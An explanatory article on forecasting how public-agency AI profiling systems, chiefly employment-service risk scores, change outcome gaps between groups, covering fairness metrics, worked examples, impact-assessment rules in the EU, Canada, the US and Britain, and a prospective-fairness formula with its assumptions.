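# Forecasting who gains and who loses before a public agency deploys an AI system

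## What a forecast of distributional effects is

A distributional projection is a forecast of how a public agency's planned AI system will change outcomes for different groups of people. The outcomes are events in people's lives, such as getting a job, receiving a benefit payment, being investigated for fraud or getting a school place. The groups may be women and men, citizens and foreign nationals, or the residents of two districts. A projection can form part of an impact assessment, a documented study of the system's likely effects that is completed before the agency starts using it.

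Such a forecast could apply to many systems that governments now have. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) lists criminal justice systems that use predictions to allocate supervision, child protection services that use them to target home inspections, border authorities that sort residence applications, and employment services that select jobseekers for support. Employment services are a good first example because each step from data to result is easy to see. In Sweden, the employment service's caseworkers use a statistical tool when deciding whether a jobseeker should join Rusta och matcha, a programme for people who have been out of work for a long time or need more help with their search. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Swedish data protection authority had opened a review of the tool after tips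 and press reports. Critics in the press had accused the tool of discriminating against jobseekers.

### One case through an employment office

When a 45-year-old warehouse worker loses her job and registers as unemployed, the employment service already holds records on her. In the German data that Kern and colleagues used, such records yielded 157 variables, including the length of past jobs, earlier spells on benefits, the last wage, schooling and age. A model trained on the histories of earlier jobseekers turns her records into a score, which is the number or category that a model gives to a person or case. Here the score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates her risk of long-term unemployment, defined in Germany as being unemployed for more than a year without a break.

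A score has no effect until somebody acts on it, and the decision rule is how scores and human judgement together turn into decisions. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) describes a simple rule from Kentucky. The model sorts new benefit claimants by risk into 20 bands of equal size, and the office invites the highest-risk band to a compulsory training programme, then works down the bands until the budget runs out. Other rules leave more to the staff. The Flemish employment service has used its scores only to help caseworkers and managers decide whom to contact first (Zezulka and Genin, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, 2024). In Austria, counsellors would have been able to override the score, and a court relied on this when it found the system lawful (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public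 Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). Where staff have that freedom, a forecast has to estimate how they will use it, because their choices are part of the decision rule.

Suppose the caseworker offers the woman a course. Her outcome is whether she has found work a year later. Her two potential outcomes are whether she would have found work by then with the course and whether she would have without it. The effect of the course on her is the difference between the two, and nobody can observe both.

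The risk score does not measure how much a course would help someone. Two people may both have a score of 0.6, while a course would lower one person's score to 0.4 and leave the other's unchanged. Van Landeghem and colleagues make the same point about policy, noting that a profiling model can identify people at risk but cannot show whether a programme would help them.

An outcome gap is the difference between two groups in a real-world result. In Swiss administrative records from 2003, Zezulka and Genin found that 43.6 per cent of unemployed women and 39.7 per cent of unemployed men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. The gap between non-citizens (51.5 per cent) and citizens (35.7 per cent) was 15.8 points. A distributional projection is a forecast of what would happen to rates and gaps like these if the agency deployed the AI system.

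### Fair predictions and fair outcomes

Developers who test a model for fairness usually measure something else. A training-time fairness metric describes how predictions or errors fall across groups in data that the agency collected before deployment. Three of these metrics recur in the literature:

- Statistical parity holds when the model labels the same share of each group as high-risk.
- Equal opportunity holds when, among the people who do become long-term unemployed, the model labels the same share of each group as high-risk.
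- The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who in fact find work in time, and developers compare it between groups.

These metrics can reveal real differences. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, found that at the Flemish model's most accurate setting, jobseekers of foreign origin who later found a job were 2.6 times more likely to have been wrongly labelled high-risk. Whether that mistake hurts them depends on how the agency uses the label. In Flanders it could mean an earlier call from a caseworker. France's employment service is testing an algorithm that applies 26 criteria to each file to select jobseekers for checks, according to 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026), and a wrong label there would lead to an inspection. Struyven's slides for Maynooth University's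 *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* also link the seriousness of misclassification to whether the service is supporting jobseekers or monitoring them.

Even when the label is used only to offer help, offices differ over who should get it. Zezulka and Genin contrast "doves", who give training to the people at highest risk, with "hawks", who consider those people hopeless cases and withhold training from them on grounds of efficiency.

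A hypothetical employment office illustrates how the use of a model's predictions can change the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. The office serves 1,000 unemployed women and 1,000 unemployed men, and has 400 places on a course that lowers any participant's risk of long-term unemployment by 10 percentage points. Until now, caseworkers have given 200 places to women and 200 to men. A new model labels 300 of the women and 100 of the men as high-risk. A dovish office gives the places to these 400 people. A hawkish office excludes them and holds a lottery among everyone else, so on average 175 places go to women and 225 to men.

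| Who gets the 400 places | Women on the course | Men on the course | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice, no model | 200 | 200 | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| The high-risk | 300 | 100 | 43% | 41% | 2 points |
| Everyone except the high-risk | 175 | 225 | 44.25% | 39.75% | 4.5 points |
| Either rule, after the developer imposes statistical parity | 200 | 200 | 44% | 40% | 4 points |

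The dovish and hawkish offices use the same scores, which violate statistical parity by labelling 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men. Yet the gap halves in the dovish office and grows in the hawkish one. If the developer repairs the model so that it labels 200 people of each sex, the gap returns to 4 points under both rules. The repair prevents the harm to women under the hawkish rule, but it also removes their gain under the dovish rule. When Zezulka and Genin simulated such rules on the Swiss records, scores with a parity constraint left a wider gender gap than scores without one.

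Real plans have differed in this way. The Austrian employment service designed a system that sorted job seekers into three groups. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the design from official documents. Group A had a better than 66 per cent chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months. Group C had less than a 25 per cent chance of at least six months' work within two years. Both were to receive less support so that the money could go to group B, because the service had found that expensive programmes did little for A or C. The model also had a variable for "obligations of care" that applied only to women. This made a woman with children more likely to be placed in group C and so receive less support. Under a rule that put high-risk people first, the same variable would have moved her up the queue. The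 service had planned to make the tool compulsory for counsellors from January 2021, according to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), but the data protection authority stopped it in August 2020. A court annulled that decision five years later, but by then the service had deleted the data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

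Kern and colleagues used the records of some 300,000 German jobseekers to test how the selection rule affects who qualifies for support. They trained models to predict long-term unemployment, then compared rules that select the riskiest 10 or 25 per cent of cases with a rule, inspired by Austria, that selects the middle half. Non-Germans were less likely than Germans to qualify under the high-risk rules and considerably more likely to qualify under the middle rule. These results cover eligibility but not what people gain from the support. Kern and colleagues warn that some programmes help some groups and not others, that participation can end in a cycle of precarious jobs, and that being made to attend because of a wrong score is itself a burden. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes fairness in risk predictions, in actions (who goes into which programme)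 and in value (what people get out of it).

Metrics that count errors have a further weakness, because the system changes the outcomes that developers use to count them. Suppose the model correctly rates the warehouse worker as high-risk, she takes the course because of her score, and she finds a job. In next year's data she appears as a false positive. Zezulka and Genin cite a 2022 proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model with equal error rates across groups in the training data will lose that equality after deployment because it changes decisions, as intended. Zezulka and Genin therefore argue for prospective fairness, which means judging a system by how one expects outcome gaps to change from before deployment to after.

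### Compared with what, for which groups, over what period

A predicted change in a gap between groups has a definite meaning only once the forecaster has specified the baseline, the groups and the time horizon.

Who counts as a loser depends on the baseline. In the invented office, men do one point worse under the dovish rule than under the old practice, but one point better than they would with no courses at all, when 42 per cent of them would become long-term unemployed. The choice of baseline can also exaggerate a system's benefit. Van Landeghem and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.0 per cent for the Flemish model, against 50.2 per cent for a lottery and 58.0 per cent for a rule that labels people with little education as high-risk. An agency that already follows the education rule gains 8 points of accuracy from the model, rather than the roughly 16 points it would gain if it were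 using a lottery.

The natural baseline for a projection is what the agency does now, but this can be hard to establish. German caseworkers already profile jobseekers using their own judgement. Kern and colleagues could not reconstruct those judgements from the administrative data, so they could compare models and rules with one another but not with current practice.

The choice of groups can hide an effect. In the same German study, women and men had nearly equal chances of a high-risk label, so an assessment by sex alone would have found almost no difference. The chances did differ between Germans and non-Germans, most of all for non-German men. Kern and colleagues chose gender and nationality because the German constitution protects both, and they caution that two yes-or-no variables may capture only part of the bias. A forecast should report each group's rate as well as the gap between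 groups, because a gap can also narrow when the better-off group becomes worse off, which accounts for half of the improvement in the dovish office.

Agencies also disagree on the period that defines long-term unemployment. The Flemish model uses six months and the German definition uses a year, while the Austrian system looked at both seven months and two years. The length matters most for training, because time on a course still counts as unemployment under the German definition. Someone who starts an eight-month course straight away and finds a job five months after it ends counts as a failure under the one-year measure, but as a success under the Austrian two-year measure if she keeps the job for six months. A short period can therefore make a useful course look harmful, and make the group that receives more training look worse off.

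An agency that wants one-year results for everyone who registered in the system's first year has to wait two years after launch, because some people register at the end of that year.

### The system's own effect and the future as a whole

A projection is also narrower than an economic forecast. Zezulka and Genin aim to estimate the effect of the new policy with other things equal, and they expressly do not try to predict future economic conditions. The unemployment rate of women two years from now, for example, will depend on the business cycle, new laws and many other factors besides the employment office's software.

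Suppose that the invented office adopts the dovish rule just as a recession begins, and that the recession adds 3 points to women's long-term unemployment and 6 points to men's. The published rates become 46 per cent for women and 47 per cent for men. Women's rate was 4 points higher than men's before the launch and is now 1 point lower, so someone who simply compared the two periods would attribute a 5-point change in the gap to the system. The system caused 2 points of that change, and the recession caused the other 3. Long-term unemployment is also higher for both sexes than before the launch, although the system lowered the rate for women.

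Zezulka and Genin conclude that a shock of this kind does not threaten their method. That is true for the quantity they want to estimate, but the two kinds of forecast are not fully separate, because the system's effect can depend on the state of the economy. A course that leads to jobs when employers are hiring may not do so in a slump, and they accept that a serious downturn could break the assumptions behind their calculation. A careful projection therefore includes the conditions under which it should hold, such as a labour market much like the one in the records. To check the projection afterwards, an agency needs data on comparable people or offices that went without the system during the same months, as well as figures from before and after the launch.

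## What current rules ask agencies to forecast

The European Union, Canada, the United States, Britain and the Council of Europe each have an instrument that guides public bodies in assessing an AI system before launch. None requires an agency to estimate how an outcome gap will change. The instruments differ in legal force, and the European Union's does not yet apply.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but not systems for critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the main duties for systems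 of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment and a draft explanatory notice. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and deployers will have to use the final version.

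**Canada.** The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version.

**United States.** Federal agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The memorandum, which replaced one from 2024, gave agencies until April 2026 to document that they follow its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply.

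In Britain, the relevant law is a general one, the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity in everything they do. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in the Bridges case of 2020.

The **Council of Europe**, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024, a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is guidance, so agencies have to follow it only if their own government requires it.

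| | EU: Article 27 | Canada: questionnaire | US: M-25-21 | Britain: equality duty | Council of Europe: HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The agency | The department | The agency, with an internal reviewer | The public body, which cannot delegate the duty | Any organisation that adopts the method |
| Must it name affected groups? | Yes | It describes its clients and how the system performs for different groups | Only those that appear in the data, where applicable | It must consider race, sex, age and other protected characteristics | Yes |
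| Outcomes, or outputs and risks? | Risks of harm | Mostly risks, plus expected performance | Expected benefits and potential impacts | Effects on equality, by any reasonable method | Risks to rights |
| Does it want a number? | No | Yes, a risk score | Metrics or qualitative analysis | No | No, graded levels |
| Comparison with current practice? | No | Reasons for automating | Yes, for benefits | Not prescribed | No |
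| Must the agency revisit it? | Yes, when the information changes | Yes, on a schedule and after changes | Yes, periodically | Yes, the duty continues | Yes |
| Must the agency publish it? | A summary, with exceptions | Yes, the final results | No | It depends on the nation | No |

An agency can comply with any of these rules without writing down the assumptions behind a forecast, such as how often caseworkers will follow the AI system's score.

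### Who has to make the assessment

The binding rules all place the duty on the agency, for good reason. A developer can measure a model's errors but does not know whether an employment office will offer its courses to the jobseekers at highest risk or withhold courses from them. The agency knows its own decision rule but often lacks information about the model.

Under Article 27, the agency takes account of the information the developer supplies. In similar cases it may also rely on an assessment the developer has already carried out, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. An assessment written for an office that uses scores to decide whom to phone first would be a poor guide for one that uses the same scores to ration courses, so much depends on which cases count as similar. US agencies that cannot see a supplier's code, model or data must test the system from outside,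 for instance by sending the supplier test cases and examining the results.

In the Bridges case, the civil liberties campaigner Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police for scanning crowds in Cardiff with software that compares passing faces with a watchlist. The manufacturer had refused to reveal which faces it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The court could see why a company might do that, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex, which they had never tried to do. The force also pointed out that officers checked each match before approaching anyone, but the court held that this safeguard did not satisfy the duty.

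The judges found that the force had not made reasonable enquiries about possible bias, while accepting that the duty does not demand the impossible. They did not find that the software was biased. One of the force's officers had examined the alerts by sex and ethnicity, but the force deleted the images of people who did not match, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. Without that, it is impossible to say how often the software wrongly flagged women compared with men.

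The judgment only partly supports the use of distributional projections. A public body cannot plead ignorance, even if its supplier keeps information secret. But while the police had to investigate bias in the software's matches, the court did not tell them to forecast whom officers would stop as a result, or how that would differ from ordinary policing. The equality duty is worded broadly enough to cover such a forecast, and a public body could use one to show due regard. It could instead rely on a test of error rates and a consultation, if those were reasonable enquiries in the circumstances.

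### Risks of harm and expected results

An agency assessing a system under Article 27 must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long it will use it, and how often. It must list the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The Commission's draft template presents the same structure as a series of questions.

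The hawkish employment office in the earlier example, which excludes high-risk people from its courses, could complete the part on harm in two sentences, by stating that the model labels more women than men as high-risk and that women may therefore lose places on courses. This would be true and relevant, but the office would not have to estimate how many places women would lose or how much the gap in long-term unemployment would grow.

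It is also uncertain whether Article 27 would apply to this office. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, but it is debatable whether a training course is an essential service. A report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warned that unclear classification could create loopholes and found that many developers and users of high-risk AI do not know how to assess it systematically. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the consumer group CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

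Most agencies that score people will already have to complete a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), from the board of European data protection authorities, lists profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as one reason to complete an assessment. Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Digital Omnibus brought "greater allowances" for Article 27 assessments. One version of *Article 27*, which appears to include the amendment, lets an agency refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. That saves work, but it is risky if the data protection assessment concentrates on privacy and data security and has little on who gets a job or a benefit.

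Canadian departments answer a wider range of questions. The 20 questions on impact cover rights, equality, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether the department can reverse it. Departments also report how well the system performs for clients with different personal characteristics, and describe the expected benefits for clients and expected performance against targets. A department could include a projection of outcome gaps in these answers, but it doesn't have to.

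The American memorandum is the most explicit about results. Agencies must design pre-launch tests to "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and must update their impact assessments with "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". A target variable is what one chooses to predict or measure. For a jobseeker programme, the share of people still unemployed after a year would fit this description much better than the share the model labels high-risk.

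The memorandum has weaker requirements about groups. An agency must document potential effects on civil rights and civil liberties, and its plans for dealing with problems such as unlawful discrimination. Where applicable, it must also describe what its data contain about legally protected classes. It does not have to break down expected results by group. The 2024 memorandum that this one replaced directed agencies to check systems affecting people's rights for significant disparities in performance across demographic groups. An agency could have met that requirement by measuring how well a system performed for each group, without forecasting any change in outcomes.

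These practices apply only where an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. OMB presumes that systems meet this test if they decide who gets critical federal benefits or detect benefit fraud, though an official can rebut the presumption in writing. An office whose caseworkers treat the system's score as one consideration among many might argue that the system doesn't meet the test. Whether it does depends on how caseworkers use the score in practice, which the office may not know before launch.

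### Comparisons and numbers

M-25-21 is also unusual in requiring the assessment to state the system's expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", using metrics or qualitative analysis. The benefit may concern costs, customer experience or other positive results. This comparison provides the baseline that a projection needs, but only for benefits, and the agency may calculate them for the public as a whole.

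The invented employment office has equal numbers of women and men, and the course helps everyone equally. Long-term unemployment across the whole office is therefore 42 per cent whether the office keeps the old practice, gives the places to the high-risk, or excludes them. An official who compared only these totals would conclude that the choice made no difference, and would miss the changes in the gap between women and men.

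Canada's questionnaire does produce a number, although it measures something else. A department answers 65 questions about risk, which carry up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, which carry up to 77. The share of the 169 points that it collects determines the system's impact level:

- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent.
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent.
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent.
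- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent.

If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. Suppose a planned system scores 96 risk points, or 57 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, it is just under the threshold and stays at Level III. With 62, the deduction lowers its risk score to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The level determines the kind of peer review the department must arrange and how far humans must be involved in decisions. The extra point might come from better record-keeping or privacy protection, which could be useful but need not change anyone's chance of getting a benefit or a job.

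The weights also show how far the score is from a forecast. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. Under the official instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has never studied whether its system could harm a group may get a lower risk score than one that looked and found a problem.

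The questionnaire sorts projects so that riskier ones receive more scrutiny, and a rough scale may be good enough for that. But a score of 57 per cent does not mean that harm has a 57 per cent chance of occurring or that the system will affect 57 per cent of clients.

### How a severity-and-likelihood scale works

Many rights assessments use graded levels instead of points. The European Commission's research directorate published an example in May 2026 for researchers applying for EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. The document is expert advice, not official EU guidance, and creates no legal duties. It is separate from the draft template for Article 27.

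Assessors take one right at a time, such as privacy or equal treatment, and rate the risk to it as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the probability of the harm, the number of people affected, the gravity of the harm and the difficulty of putting it right, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). In Mantelero's approach, the first two determine the likelihood of harm and the last two its severity, which together give the level of risk. The assessor does not turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights, so an excellent result for privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. Canada's questionnaire adds all its risk points together, so it does not prevent such offsetting.

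HUDERIA uses similar factors: the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible, and its probability. It counts the number of people towards severity, while Mantelero counts it towards likelihood, so two assessors following the two methods could agree on every fact and still report different severities for the same system.

Here is how one assessor might rate the risk to equal treatment in the fictional employment office, where the harm is losing a place on a course. The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor might choose different ones.

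| | Excluding the high-risk: harm to women | Favouring the high-risk: harm to men |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high | Very high |
| People affected | Low: 25 fewer places per 1,000 women | Medium: 100 fewer places per 1,000 men |
| Gravity | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of putting it right | Medium | Medium |
| Change in the outcome gap | From 4 to 4.5 points | From 4 to 2 points |

On these ratings, favouring high-risk people looks at least as dangerous as excluding them, and perhaps more so, because it takes places from more people. Yet favouring them halves the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men, while excluding them widens it. The assessor applied the scale correctly, but it covers only what a group may lose, not what another group gains or how unequal results were to begin with.

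An estimated change in the gap can also be checked later against the actual change. If an agency forecasts a fall from 4 points to 2 and the gap after a year is 3.5, it can investigate why. A rating of medium risk could be consistent with almost any result. The estimate should also include a range of uncertainty, whereas an assessor unsure between medium and high has to pick one.

The scale is better suited to harms that administrative records do not capture. A fraud investigation can be humiliating even when it ends without a penalty, and an agency may have no data on this. An assessor can still judge how serious the humiliation would be and how many people might suffer it. A small municipality without statisticians or records of past outcomes can also produce graded ratings, and could use them to decide which harms deserve a proper estimate.

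### Updating and publishing the assessment

A forecast made before launch rests on plans that may change. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system starts operating, to confirm that the answers match what they built. After that they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. US agencies reassess periodically and after significant modifications. Under Article 27, an agency updates its information when it considers that something on the list has changed, so the agency largely decides when its assessment is out of date.

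In Britain, the equality duty continues after an AI system launches, and a public body must consider any new disparity it learns of. Like the monitoring that Canada and the United States require, this duty does not oblige anyone to compare later outcome gaps with an earlier forecast.

Outsiders can examine the Canadian assessments most easily, because departments must publish the final results on the government's open data portal. In the EU, the agency sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, but does not have to wait for approval. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The public can read most entries, but not those on law enforcement, migration and border control. In Britain, Scottish and Welsh regulations require public bodies to assess new policies and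 publish the results. English bodies must publish information showing that they comply with the duty, but need not publish an assessment of each system.

American agencies publish an annual list of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but they can keep the impact assessment internal. A reviewer who had no part in developing the system must comment on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see those comments and sign. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and people outside it may never learn what benefit the agency expected.

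M-25-21 also exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies should still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. The exemption makes it easier to try a system on a small scale before a full launch. But people who choose to take part may differ from those who decline, so the results may be a poor guide to what will happen when the agency uses the system on everyone.

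## Calculating a future gap from past records

An agency can forecast an outcome gap before it runs a pilot, using the records of people it has already dealt with. Zezulka and Genin give a formula for this and prove it correct when five conditions hold. They use it to put their idea of prospective fairness into practice. They do not claim that any one gap is the right measure, and the formula works equally well for women and men, citizens and non-citizens, or any other groups and outcomes that the records distinguish.

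### Three numbers for every profile

The forecaster starts by dividing each group into profiles. A profile is a set of people whose records look the same, such as women over 50 who have no degree and were unemployed twice before. For every profile, and every decision the office could take about it, the forecaster needs three numbers:

- The outcome rate is the share of people with that profile who became long-term unemployed after receiving that decision.
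- The profile share is the proportion of the group that has the profile.
- The future allocation is the share of people with the profile who will receive the decision under the new system.

Multiplying the three numbers for each combination of profile and decision, and then adding up the products, gives the group's future rate of long-term unemployment. In symbols:

P_post(Y | a) = Σ P_pre(Y | a, x, d) × P_pre(x | a) × P_post(d | a, x)

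Here Y is long-term unemployment, a is the group, x is a profile and d is a decision. "Pre" and "post" mean before and after deployment, and Σ is the sum over all combinations of x and d. The forecaster runs the calculation for women and for men, then subtracts one result from the other to get the future gap.

The outcome rates and the profile shares come from the agency's records, but the forecaster has to assume the future allocation because nobody has yet used the new system to decide anything. If the system is fully automatic, the agency's plan supplies the allocation rule. Zezulka and Genin, for instance, express the Austrian design as a rule that gives support to people whose scores lie between a lower and an upper limit, and to nobody else. If caseworkers may depart from the score, the forecaster also has to assume how often they will. The forecast therefore holds only if the office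 allocates its places as assumed.

### An example with 2,000 jobseekers

Another hypothetical employment office has 1,000 unemployed women and 1,000 unemployed men. It has only two profiles, high-risk and low-risk, and a training course that helps high-risk people more than low-risk people.

| | Share of women | Share of men | Long-term unemployed without training | Long-term unemployed with training | Trained today | Trained under the new rule |
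|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 60% | 40% | 60% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| Low-risk | 40% | 60% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 0% |

Today the office trains 20 per cent of the people in every profile, which takes 400 places. Among high-risk people, the rate is 60 per cent for the 80 per cent without training and 45 per cent for the 20 per cent with training, so the overall rate is 57 per cent. The same calculation for low-risk people gives 29 per cent. The women's rate is 0.6 × 57 + 0.4 × 29 = 45.8 per cent and the men's is 0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 29 = 40.2 per cent, a gap of 5.6 percentage points.

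The new rule divides all 400 training places among the 1,000 high-risk people, so that 40 per cent of both the women and the men in that group get training. Long-term unemployment falls to 54 per cent among high-risk people and rises to 30 per cent among low-risk people, who get no training. Overall, it falls to 44.4 per cent for women and 39.6 per cent for men, and the gap narrows to 4.8 percentage points.

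The rule treats high-risk men and high-risk women the same. It narrows the gap only because more of the women are high-risk, so they get 240 of the 400 places. Both sexes do better on average, but low-risk men and women do slightly worse. Among the 2,000 jobseekers, 30 fewer high-risk people and 10 more low-risk people become long-term unemployed.

The forecast depends on the assumed allocation of places. If caseworkers hand out half of the places in the old way and half by the new rule, the gap falls to 5.2 points. Because the course has a limited effect, the gap would still be 3 points even with 1,000 places, enough for every high-risk person.

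### The five conditions

The formula applies past figures to people who have not yet registered, and it needs five assumptions to do so.

*Consistency* means that a person's recorded outcome is the one that follows from her recorded decision. An office breaks this condition if it records both a three-day introduction and a six-month programme as "computer course". The recorded outcome rate then mixes the two, and the forecast will be wrong if the new system sends people only to the long one. The Swiss records similarly use "no programme" both for people whose caseworker decided against one and for people who found a job before their caseworker had assigned anything. This makes assigning no programme look more effective than it is. Zezulka and Genin therefore estimated when a programme would have started for each person without one, and removed 5,076 people who had found work by that date.

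*Unconfoundedness* means that the records contain everything that influenced both the past decision and the outcome. Suppose that caseworkers in the imaginary office have always picked the keenest high-risk people for training, and that the records have no field for keenness. Without the course, 50 per cent of these people would have become long-term unemployed. The course therefore lowers their risk by 5 points, not the 15 suggested by comparing 45 with 60 per cent. Suppose the course would also lower the risk by 5 points for everyone else at high risk, and the new rule picks high-risk people at random. The rate for the whole high-risk group after the launch is then 56 per cent, instead of the forecast 54. The gap narrows to 5.2 points, half the forecast improvement. Men's long-term unemployment rises from 40.2 to 40.4 per cent, though it was forecast to fall to 39.6.

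The condition has to hold both before and after the launch. A fully automatic system meets it after the launch because it can use only what is in the data. The condition fails if a caseworker continues to pick the keenest people from a list of those at high risk.

*Overlap* means that every kind of person who will get a particular decision under the new system sometimes got that decision before. If the office has never sent anyone over 60 on the course and the new system will, the records contain no outcome rate for people over 60 who took it, so the forecaster has nothing to multiply. Using the rate for people in their fifties may be sensible, but it is a further assumption. The same problem arises if the agency introduces a new course along with the system. Overlap is needed only for combinations that will occur, so the lack of records for people under 25 on the course doesn't matter if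 the new system won't send any of them.

*Stable effects* means that a decision has the same effect on a given kind of person before and after deployment. If local warehouses hire 50 forklift drivers a year, a forklift course for 40 people may get most of them a job, but the same course for 200 people cannot. The theorem requires the outcome rate with the course and the rate without it to each stay the same, which is stricter than requiring equal effects. If a recession adds 5 points to every rate in the table above, the course helps as much as before, but the forecast for each sex is 5 points too low. The forecast gap of 4.8 points is still correct because the error is the same for women and men.

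*No feedback* means that the people who register after the launch have the same mix of profiles as those who registered before. Seasonal workers could break this condition. If the course gets them a job for the summer, they return in the winter with a more recent job and a completed course on their records, and the model may no longer rate them as high-risk. Zezulka and Genin concede that the condition is, strictly speaking, false. They hope the error is small, because new registrations come from the large number of people in work, and the employment service has much less influence on them than on those already unemployed.

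The proof combines these assumptions in a few lines. The future rate for women is the average of the future rates for each combination of profile and decision, weighted by the number of women in each. The no-feedback assumption lets the forecaster use today's profile shares as part of those weights. Under consistency and unconfoundedness, the rate among women with a given profile who receive the course equals the rate that all women with that profile would have if they received it. The stable-effects assumption lets the forecaster apply that rate from the old records to the new system, and overlap guarantees that the old records contain it.

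### Why a fair model can become unfair without changing

The same arithmetic affects fairness metrics computed at training time. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, consider a population that stays the same while the decisions about it change. Each profile's outcome rate is a weighted average of its rates with and without the intervention, so it changes when officials intervene more or less often. Metrics that compare predictions with outcomes also change, including error rates and predictive values, such as the share of people labelled high-risk who become long-term unemployed. Statistical parity does not change, because it depends only on the labels.

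Zezulka and Genin conclude from this result that error rates or predictive values that are equal across groups at training must become unequal after deployment. They put this slightly more softly in an earlier workshop paper, *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), writing that equality at training "virtually ensures" its later loss. Mishler and Dalmasso proved a still weaker claim, that the metrics will in general shift and that the equality breaks if they shift by different amounts in the two groups.

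The imaginary office is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because the model's predictive value changes there but stays equal for women and men. Today, 57 per cent of the people labelled high-risk in each group become long-term unemployed. Under the new rule, 54 per cent in each group do.

The predictive values are no longer equal if the office gives 300 of the places to high-risk women and 100 to high-risk men. Then 52.5 per cent of the high-risk women and about 56 per cent of the high-risk men become long-term unemployed, so by this metric the unchanged model has become unfair. Yet the overall rate is now 43.5 per cent for women and 40.5 per cent for men. The gap of 3 points is narrower than under either of the other allocations, though men do slightly worse than they do today. A team that monitored only predictive values would therefore flag the allocation that narrows the gap most.

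Mishler and Dalmasso's own simulation follows a similar course. In one group of loan applicants, 80 per cent have high incomes, compared with 60 per cent in the other, and a loan multiplies anyone's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten. At first the model's predictions are equally reliable for both groups. Lenders then approve more loans for people in the poorer group who the model predicts will not become homeowners. More of these people buy homes, so the model's negative predictions become less reliable for their group, and the metric worsens as lenders approve more of these loans.

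Mishler and Dalmasso recommend testing a model against potential outcomes instead, such as what would happen to each person without the intervention. In the imaginary office, 60 per cent of high-risk people would become long-term unemployed without training, however the office allocates its places, so a metric built on that figure does not change with the allocation. Such a metric is hard to calculate because it requires unconfoundedness or an experiment. Zezulka and Genin add that an agency still could not use it to learn how its policy affects the gap.

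### The Swiss simulation

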